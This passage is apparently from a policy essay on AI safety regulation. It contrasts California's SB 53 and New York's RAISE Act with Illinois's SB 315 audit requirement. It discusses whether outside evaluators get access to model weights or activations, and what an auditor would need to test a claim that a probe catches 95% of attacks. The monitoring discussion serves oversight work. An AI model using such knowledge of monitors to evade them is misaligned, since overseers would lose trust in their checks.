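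California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither gives outside evaluators a right to access weights or activations. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the public can learn that an evaluator took part, but a developer could comply even if its evaluators had seen only text.

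Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits need not involve interpretability, because an auditor can check much of a developer's compliance with its own safety framework from documents, logs and interviews. But an auditor testing a claim that a probe catches 95% of attacks would need at least the probe's scores on texts the developer had not seen.
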